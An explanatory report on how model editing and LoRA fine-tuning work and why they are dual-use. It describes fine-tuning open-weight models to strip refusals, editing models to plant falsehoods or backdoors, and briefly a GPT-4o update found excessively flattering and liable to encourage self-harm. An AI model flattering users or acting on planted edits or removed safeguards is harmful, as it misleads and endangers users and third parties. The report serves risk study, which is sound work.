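# Dual-use risks of model editing and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

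## What are model editing and low-rank fine-tuning, and why are they dual-use?

Model editing and low-rank fine-tuning are ways to change an AI language model after its developer has trained it. Model editing changes a specific fact or association without changing the rest of the model. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), trains a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour more broadly. Companies, universities and hobbyists use both methods because they cost very little compared with training a new model. Both are dual-use because people can use model editing to insert errors as well as correct them, and can use LoRA to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests as well as to draft legal documents.

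### Weights, training and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. The weights determine what the model outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. Software stores the weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and running the model mostly involves multiplying by one matrix after another. People can't find a particular fact just by reading the numbers in these tables.

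Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled habits in dealing with people. Developers instil those habits through further training, in which they show the model good answers to imitate and reward the outputs that people prefer. This includes safety training, which instils the habit of declining harmful requests.

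A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as the rest of its behavior, so anything that changes the weights can weaken it. Training a model to refuse a question also doesn't erase the answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Companies that host their own models often add filters, which are separate software that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Because the filters aren't part of the weights, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them.

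### Two ways to change a finished model

The most direct way to change a finished model is to train it further. Full fine-tuning can update every weight, but few people can afford it for the largest models. Model editing and LoRA avoid most of that cost, but they suit different tasks.

Model editing was developed to correct facts that go out of date after a model is trained. For example, a model trained before an election may keep naming the old prime minister. To correct it, an editor states the fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the country, its head of government, a name), and the method changes the model so that the new object replaces the old one. According to *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a good edit is usually expected to make the model give the new answer, even when the question is reworded, without changing its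 answers on unrelated matters. Many techniques are locate-and-edit methods, which find the weights tied to the fact and change them with a computed update. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, lists several that need only one example of the fact. It also notes a second benign use, removing sensitive data from a model.

LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), a family of methods that update or add only a small share of a model's weights. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. In a comparison by Youssef and colleagues, the added weights amount to about 1% of the model's size. They form an adapter, a small file that its maker can share on its own or merge into the model. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*,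 LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can produce higher-quality results.

Developers ordinarily fine-tune models for tasks such as legal drafting and medical note-taking, or for minority languages that the large companies serve badly. A clinic that wanted notes in its own format would collect a few hundred good ones and train an adapter on them, leaving the original model unchanged. Model editing would be the wrong tool because it changes facts that link a subject to an object, and a note format isn't that kind of fact.

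### What dual-use means here

A technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. With AI, the term applies at two levels that are easy to confuse. One is the model's abilities. A system that writes working code can also help write malware. Similarly, Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the biology and chemistry skills that make a model commercially and academically valuable also seem to make it dangerous in the wrong hands.

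The modification itself is also dual-use, because the intent behind it comes entirely from the person who chooses the data. An editing method inserts the new "fact" it is given without checking whether it is true. Fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever its examples show, whether that is writing careful medical notes or complying with requests it used to decline.

### Three harms, with different victims

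Someone can change a model so that it is willing to help with requests it used to refuse. The user gets the help they wanted, and the victim is someone who never used the model, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, run and change) fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

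**Capability.** Someone can also train a model to be better at a dangerous task. The victims are again outsiders, but the attacker may not have been able to cause the harm alone. A model must be both willing and capable to give serious help with harm. If it has no refusals but knows little chemistry, it will answer a chemist's question fluently but wrongly, and an expert model with intact refusals won't answer at all. A test that only counts refusals therefore doesn't measure how much danger a modified model adds, because it ignores the quality of the answers.

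Safeguards also differ in whether they target a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, as refusal training does, or its capability, as filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data does. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks. But capability also depends partly on the information a user supplies. They also report that, in one experiment, a model that lacked knowledge of the subject because of filtering could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer.

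An attacker can edit a model to deceive its own users. Youssef and colleagues describe an actor who publishes a model and claims that it summarises news articles better than its rivals. The claim may be true, but the model may also carry edits that make it spread false information or tilt readers towards a political view. A user who notices something odd is likely to put it down to an ordinary AI mistake. They also describe a hypothetical bank whose loan-screening model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. The applicant who planted it gets the loan every time, at the bank's expense.

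Youssef and colleagues distinguish four groups that a doctored model could harm: its creators, those who fine-tune it, direct users, and indirect users, who only read or run its output. They rate the creators and fine-tuners as hard to fool, though a doctored copy of their model could hurt their reputation. Direct users are more exposed, and indirect users are the most exposed because they may not know that a model wrote the text, let alone which model. For example, a journalist who polishes articles with a doctored model could pass its errors to millions of readers.

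These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements, and the paper addresses two obvious objections. The first is that most people use commercial chatbots, not models downloaded from a sharing site. The paper replies that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations do run models locally, which is a fair answer as far as readers are concerned, since one newsroom has many of them. The second objection is that unaltered models already make things up and carry biases. The reply to this, which seems stronger, is that checks for bias and misinformation tend to look for systematic patterns, and a model that is wrong on one chosen subject and sound on everything else may not show any.

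Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), written when ChatGPT and Llama 2 were the usual test cases, reported that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets also compromised safety to some extent. A firm that trains a model to sort invoices can therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The firm may find out only when a customer receives an answer that the original model would have withheld.

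### Who can change the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks models by seven levels of access, from systems closed to outsiders, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. The two levels that matter most for modification are the one where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers and the next one up, where anyone can download the weights.

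Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it and fine-tune it without permission. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk at the frontier concentrates among well-resourced actors. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open models. Rented hardware lowers part of the barrier to fine-tuning. The Decoder described one such service, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, which runs customers' LoRA jobs on the company's own machines, several at a time on shared hardware to keep the cost down.

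Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a provider's service have much less control. They upload examples, and the provider trains and hosts the model, so they never handle the weights and cannot rewrite one chosen matrix as a locate-and-edit method does. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. After training, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories, including advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm, and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on both the training data and the tuned model's outputs.

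OpenAI is phasing out this route. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs, though models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Google still offers the service for closed models. Customers supply a dataset and pick an "adapter size", which determines how many weights the job trains, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

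Some models can be both downloaded and fine-tuned through a hosted service. In July 2026 Axios reported that Thinking Machines Lab had put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on the sharing site Hugging Face while also offering it for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing the weights' built-in safeguards or using the weights to help make weapons or malicious code. A breach on Tinker would take place on machines the company runs. People who download the weights agree to the same terms, but the company cannot see whether they comply.

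Insiders have the widest reach, because an employee with access to a closed model's weights can do everything an open-model user can, but to a product the public already trusts. Youssef and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this won't happen to commercial models. A thief who copied the weights would be in the same position as an open-model user, but with a more capable model than most such users have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

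### Why an open release is permanent

Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone who has the file can copy it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

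Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers but doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. Repairs don't automatically reach those copies either. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but the developer of an open one can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

Developers also cannot monitor a model once it has been downloaded. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, where it can log the request, filter it or close the account. A downloaded model runs on somebody else's machine, possibly with no internet connection, and sends nothing back. The user can also switch off any filter that came with it. Zhang lists the loss of monitoring and the loss of recall among five properties of open weights, along with broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run a model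 locally. The benefits and risks of these properties are hard to separate. For example, a hospital that keeps patient records on its own computers chooses a local model because it sends no data to the developer, which is also why the developer cannot monitor it.

The missing line also leaves less evidence of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far but does not treat this as proof of safety. That is reasonable, since harms well short of catastrophe could go unnoticed when nobody is in a position to count them. Harms are also difficult to trace to their source. Several people often modify an open model in turn, and Youssef and colleagues note that sharing sites do not verify whether a model was trained the way its uploader describes.

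Developers therefore have to make their decisions before they release the weights because afterwards, as Zhang observes, they can no longer restrict access, update filters or shut the system down. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models should trigger extra caution at lower capability levels than closed ones.

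## How does model editing change what a model says?

A locate-and-edit method treats part of a model as a lookup table and overwrites one entry. This lets the method calculate the new weights directly from the old weights, a subject and a new answer, without training the model towards that answer.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first produces an intermediate vector, and the second turns that into an output, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

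On the memory view, the intermediate vector is a key, the output is a value, and the second matrix stores the pairs. In a prompt about the Space Needle, the key stands for the subject and the value carries its properties, such as being in Seattle. For example, if there are only two pairs, and the keys k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length one, the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row is a matrix.) Real keys overlap, so changing one pair disturbs others, and most of the mathematics of editing is about keeping that disturbance small.

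### Finding a fact, and whether it helps

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run they saved every intermediate vector. On the second they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model miss the answer, "Seattle". On the third they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector carried information about the fact.

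Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, could already complete. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

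*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact barely helps predict which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the study compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that editors usually change, yet edits to the usual layers worked.

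These findings conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalise best in the same middle layers that tracing identified, but they compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing may have identified a good region of the model without being able to identify the best layer for a particular fact.

Later results also suggest caution about tracing a fact to particular layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its tracing scores closely followed editing success across the layers of one model (a correlation of 0.98) but not of another (0.33). In practice, editors mostly use a fixed set of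 layers for each model instead of locating each fact separately.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. Suppose someone wants the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Before changing any weights, ROME computes a key for the subject, k*, by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the keys at the last token. It then searches for an output vector, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" while changing how it completes "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

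The last step is to put the new pair into the matrix. Let W be the old matrix and W′ the new one. The columns of K are the keys already stored, and the columns of V are their values. ROME chooses the W′ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

The expression between the double bars is the error on the old associations, and its squared size is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The condition on the right requires the new association to hold exactly.

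The solution assumes that training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The standard way to minimise something under a condition is to add a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ. Setting the derivative to zero then gives:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the update:

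W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W′k* = v* gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The fraction is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output, divided by a single number that scales it. The change to W is one column times one row, which is called a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

C summarises how strongly the old keys point along each direction. There is no full list of the keys a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

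An example with two-number keys shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose the memory holds four copies of the key (1, 0) and one of the key (0, 1), so C is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The editor wants k* = (1, 1) to return v* = (1, 2).

At present k* returns (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 1). C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k* is 1.25, so Λ = (0, 0.8). The matrix that ROME adds to W is therefore:

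[[0, 0], [0.2, 0.8]]

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 2), as required. The common key (1, 0) now returns (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), while the rare key (0, 1) returns (0, 1.8) instead of (0, 1). ROME has put most of the change in the direction that affects fewer old associations. The squared error over the five old keys is 0.8, whereas splitting the change evenly between the two directions would have produced an error of 1.25.

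An edit of this kind works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### How researchers score an edit

Researchers usually report three metrics for an edit. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. Specificity is how often its answers about other subjects stay the same. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these metrics with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" tests generalisation, and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests specificity.

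The best-known scores come from the original ROME tests on GPT-2 XL. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generalisation on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Specificity, measured on unrelated questions, was 24.2%, the same as for the unedited model. The score is low because GPT-2 XL already got most of those questions wrong before editing. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe single edits to a small model from 2019.

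The ROME team thought this specificity test was too easy, because an edit is more likely to damage a model's answers about closely related subjects than about random ones. So they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that pair false statements with prompts about similar subjects. On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning inserted every falsehood, but the edited model rated the true answer as more likely than the false one on only 10.3% of the prompts about similar subjects. ROME inserted 99.9% of the falsehoods and scored 78.9% on those prompts, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. CounterFact is now a standard benchmark, so much of the field measures progress by how well a method makes a model state something false.

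### Editing thousands of facts

Keeping a model up to date may take thousands of edits. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles them in one batch. It drops ROME's strict condition and minimises the total error over old and new associations together. The change to the matrix is then:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs. C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances it against the old ones. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT's formula would move the output for k* to about (1, 1.56), short of the target (1, 2).

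MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It calculates what layer 8 should output, then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between layer 8's current output and that target, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes roughly equally. MEMIT runs the model again after each change because altering one layer changes the input to later ones.

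The MEMIT paper compared four methods on 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J, applying ROME one fact at a time:

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After 10,000 ROME edits, the model answered about a fifth of the edited questions correctly and almost none of the unrelated ones. Plain fine-tuning beat both older editing methods at this scale.

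### Protecting old knowledge with a null space

MEMIT limits the damage to old associations. *AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to prevent it by restricting each edit to the null space of the old keys, the directions that no old key uses. A projection matrix P removes all other directions from the update, so multiplying an old key by the update gives zero. Because P depends only on the old keys, an editor can compute it once and reuse it.

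Such empty directions hardly exist. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that old keys usually have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaEdit has to treat the least-used directions as empty. The two-number example has no empty direction either. If an editor treated the less-used direction as empty, the change would become [[0, 0], [0, 1]], ignoring a small term that AlphaEdit adds for numerical stability. The common key would keep its old output exactly, and the entire change would fall on the rare key's output.

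These small leaks add up in a real model. Across 2,000 successive edits to Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, Liu and colleagues found that errors on old knowledge kept growing under AlphaEdit and often exceeded those under MEMIT. The projection can also weaken the edit itself. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that P removes heavily used directions, so a new key that lies mostly in them loses much of its update.

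### Hypernetworks and external memories

Youssef and colleagues list two other families of methods alongside these locate-and-edit methods. Hypernetwork methods train a second neural network to produce the weight changes. MEND starts from the gradient, which shows how ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would push each weight. Its hypernetwork then converts the gradient into an update intended to change that fact and little else. MALMEN applies the same approach to large batches of facts. The hypernetwork needs training before the first edit, but each edit after that takes only seconds.

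Memory-based methods leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts separately. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a small separate model to answer questions related to them. GRACE keeps a table of vectors, called a codebook, and substitutes one of them for a layer's normal output when the input is close enough to an edited one. In-context editing, a simpler method, puts the new fact in the prompt, usually with examples of how to use it.

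Where an edit is stored affects what happens when someone passes the model on. A ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit is part of the weights, so it is copied with the model file, and there is no extra component to show that anything changed. An in-context edit is lost when someone runs the model without the prompt, and SERAC needs its memory and second model alongside the original.

### Collapse and forgetting

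A single edit can sometimes wreck a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls these "disabling edits" and found them when using ROME. MEMIT was more robust, and the paper suggests this may be because it spreads each fact over several layers. According to Youssef and colleagues, later work showed that minor changes to the methods fix this kind of damage.

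Long sequences of edits are harder to repair. A company that corrects its model every week can't hold its corrections until it has ten thousand to apply together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and batch editing on Llama 3 8B. With sequential editing, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits. The edits stopped working, and the model lost general language ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

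One proposed explanation is that the changes to the weights accumulate. If each edit ignores the ones before it, the upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit also protects earlier ones, the limit rises only logarithmically, which is much slower but still has no ceiling. With batch editing, the limit doesn't rise with the number of edits.

The proposed repair makes sequential editing produce the same weights as a single batch of the same edits, however many there are. The editor keeps a running matrix that summarises all the old and new keys, adds each new key to it, and uses it to calculate the next update. The equivalence is mathematically exact, although rounding errors can build up over many edits.

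Other repairs from 2026 also try to stop the changes from accumulating. BetaEdit adds a leakage penalty to AlphaEdit's projection and protects previous edits along with the original knowledge. In its tests on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, it still worked after 10,000 sequential edits, when most earlier methods had near-zero efficacy. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits distort the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which general ability depends. Its method filters out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traced the stability of several long-sequence editors to a normalisation step they share, and found that removing it made performance collapse at once.

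*HiEdit* (2026) goes further, to 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, by choosing different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits survive, while rival methods lose the early edits or produce broken text.

Together, these results suggest that sequential editing need not fail after a few thousand facts, but they come mostly from small models and from the developers of each repair. The old limits also matter much more to someone maintaining a model for years than to someone planting one false fact, because a single edit is far below them.

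### Realistic questions

A high efficacy score doesn't guarantee that the model will give the new answer in ordinary use. Many tests use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of the answer while checking each later token. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to insert 2,000 zsRE facts into GPT-2 XL in one batch. The efficacy of these edits was 85.0% with teacher forcing but 61.2% when the model had to write the exact answer itself. For reworded questions, the scores were 80.7% and 52.2%.

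They also tested for side effects using a measure that works even if the original model didn't know the right answer. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the most likely next token on unrelated prompts matched the original model's only 36.0% of the time. This suggests that large batches of edits can change unrelated outputs, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a single edit.

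Chen and colleagues' repair changes the target vector (v* in ROME's notation) before the weight update is calculated. A penalty pushes the less important numbers in each edit's gap towards zero, so edits overlap less. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised exact-answer efficacy from 79.5% to 88.9% and the share of matching tokens from 36.0% to 63.8%. They did not test models with more than 14 billion parameters.

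ROME and MEMIT are also weak at editing long answers. They change the model's vector at one token, usually the end of the subject's name, which may be enough to produce "Paris" but not a whole paragraph. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DynEdit* on Llama 3 8B with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference answer. On one set of long answers, the unedited model scored 20.1, ROME 23.6, MEMIT 25.0 and AlphaEdit 21.4. The DynEdit method splits the answer into overlapping windows and edits them in turn, concentrating on the passages that are hardest for the model to predict. Built on MEMIT, it scored 91.6, and 80.3 when the questions were reworded.

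### Facts the model can recite but not use

Model editing fails most persistently on questions that depend on an edited fact without asking for it directly. A model edited to name a new British prime minister may answer correctly when asked who holds the office, but fail when asked who the prime minister is married to. To answer the second question, the model must identify the prime minister and then recall that person's spouse, but the edit has changed only its answer when asked directly who the prime minister is.

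*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between recalling an edited fact and using it, on Qwen3-32B. The edits were plausible updates, such as a company getting a new chief executive, and involved invented people the model could not already know about. When the model answered without reasoning aloud, it recalled 90% to 97% of the edited facts, depending on whether they were edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Rewording the question cut this to between 38% and 63%. On questions that required the new fact as one step towards a different answer, the model scored between 3% and 4.3% across the three methods.

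Those last figures suggest that these edits attach a new answer to a subject without connecting it to the model's other knowledge. This makes editing less useful for keeping a model current. It may also mean that a model repeats a planted falsehood when asked about it directly but not when asked indirectly, although Gao and colleagues did not test for that.

Ordinary fine-tuning on reworded questions and answers did far better on the multi-step test, at 86.5%. Gao and colleagues reached 93.8% with a more elaborate form of training. They wrote a short background story around each new fact and had the model generate questions that needed the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answered using the story, and a second copy was trained to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. The second copy therefore had to learn the new fact well enough to reason with it. They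 made this copy by training a LoRA adapter on the original model, not by calculating an update to a chosen matrix.

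## How does low-rank fine-tuning change what a model does?

LoRA learns its change to a model from examples, using the same step-by-step training that produced the model, whereas a locate-and-edit method calculates its change. Researchers have disagreed about how much information LoRA's added weights can store, and therefore about which tasks it can do as well as full fine-tuning.

### Training by gradient

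Training uses a loss, a number that is higher when the model's output is worse. When a model is trained to imitate a written answer, the loss for each token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the training algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, if the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to a weight, and the learning rate (which sets the step size) is 0.01, the algorithm lowers that weight by 0.02. It then repeats this with the next batch of examples.

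Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that contain the answers and trains the model to predict every token of those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much recent work uses maths problems because software can check the final answer. The fine-tuning services that companies offer to developers generally combine LoRA with supervised training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

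### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task changes its weights along only a few independent directions. If W is a frozen weight matrix, and A and B are the two thin matrices trained beside it, the layer's output h for an input vector x is:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here r is the rank, which the user chooses, and α is a fixed number that scales the update. A has r rows and reduces the input to r numbers. B has r columns and expands those numbers to the size of the output.

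Suppose x has three numbers, r and α are both 1, A is the row (3, 0, 1) and B is the column (1, 2, 0). The update is then:

BA = [[3, 0, 1], [6, 0, 2], [0, 0, 0]]

The six trained numbers in A and B determine all nine entries of the weight update. For the input (1, 1, 1), A gives 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and B turns this into (4, 8, 0). Any other input also produces a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so a rank-one update can change the output along only one line. A rank-two update has a second row in A and a second column in B, so it can also change the output along a second line. A ROME edit is also a rank-one change.

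The saving is much larger for a matrix of realistic size. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. The count rises in proportion to the rank, so a rank-256 adapter has 12.5% as many weights as the matrix, and at rank 2,048 there is no saving.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each depends on the other. Dividing the product by r keeps the first steps about the same size at every rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, explains this by treating BA as a sum of r rank-one pieces. Each piece has the same expected first update, so dividing the sum by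 r gives an average, which doesn't grow as r increases.

Users also have to decide which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many people copied them. In later experiments, adapting the feed-forward layers worked better. Thinking Machines Lab found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter with 250 million weights in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward layers. Adapting both is now common.

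In a recent example, *TUDUM* (2026) used rank-64 LoRA in training a 27-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Turkish.

### Quantisation and QLoRA

The original weights take up memory during training even when they are frozen. Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight less precisely. In a simple 8-bit version, software divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. The weights 0.10, −0.40 and 0.25 become 32, −127 and 79. Reversing the calculation gives about 0.101, −0.400 and 0.249, with only small rounding errors. A 4-bit version has only 16 possible values, so its errors are larger.

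In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) combined a 4-bit frozen model with 16-bit LoRA matrices. To reduce the rounding problem, they quantised the weights in blocks of 64, so that one unusually large weight would reduce precision only within its block. Because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, they also spaced the 16 available values so that each would be used about equally often.

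During training, QLoRA converts each 4-bit matrix back to 16 bits when a calculation needs it. The gradient passes through the frozen matrix to reach the adapters, and only the adapters change. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning in their tests and let them fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte chip. To match full fine-tuning on large models, they had to put adapters on all the main matrices rather than on only two of the attention matrices, which was then standard.

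### Merging, swapping and stacking

After training, the owner can merge the adapter into the model by calculating W + (α/r)BA and saving the result in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the model runs at its original speed. As with a ROME edit, nothing in the file shows the change. Anyone who still has A and B can recover W by subtracting (α/r)BA.

Keeping the adapter separate makes it easy to switch between tasks. Hu and colleagues made adapters of about 35 megabytes for GPT-3, which took up 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions would therefore need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

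A company with many customers can also use several adapters at once. *CaraServe* (2024) explains that merging works poorly for this because each copy of the base model can hold only one merged adapter at a time. Instead, the company can calculate Wx for all the requests together, calculate each customer's BAx separately, and add the two. *S-LoRA* (2023) used this approach to serve thousands of adapters from one machine.

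Users can also stack adapters by adding two or more updates to the same matrix. The addition is simple, but its effect on the model is less predictable because each adapter was trained without the others. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for mixing adapters so that a model can handle tasks that no single adapter was trained for.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

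Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains vectors that go before the user's text, where they take up some of the space available for input. Adapters are small layers inserted between the existing ones. They can't be merged into the existing weights, so they slow the model down. Hu and colleagues measured delays of 21% to 30% on GPT-2 medium for one short request at a time, but only 2% to 3% with large batches. Selective tuning trains a few of the existing weights, such as the constants that layers add to their outputs.

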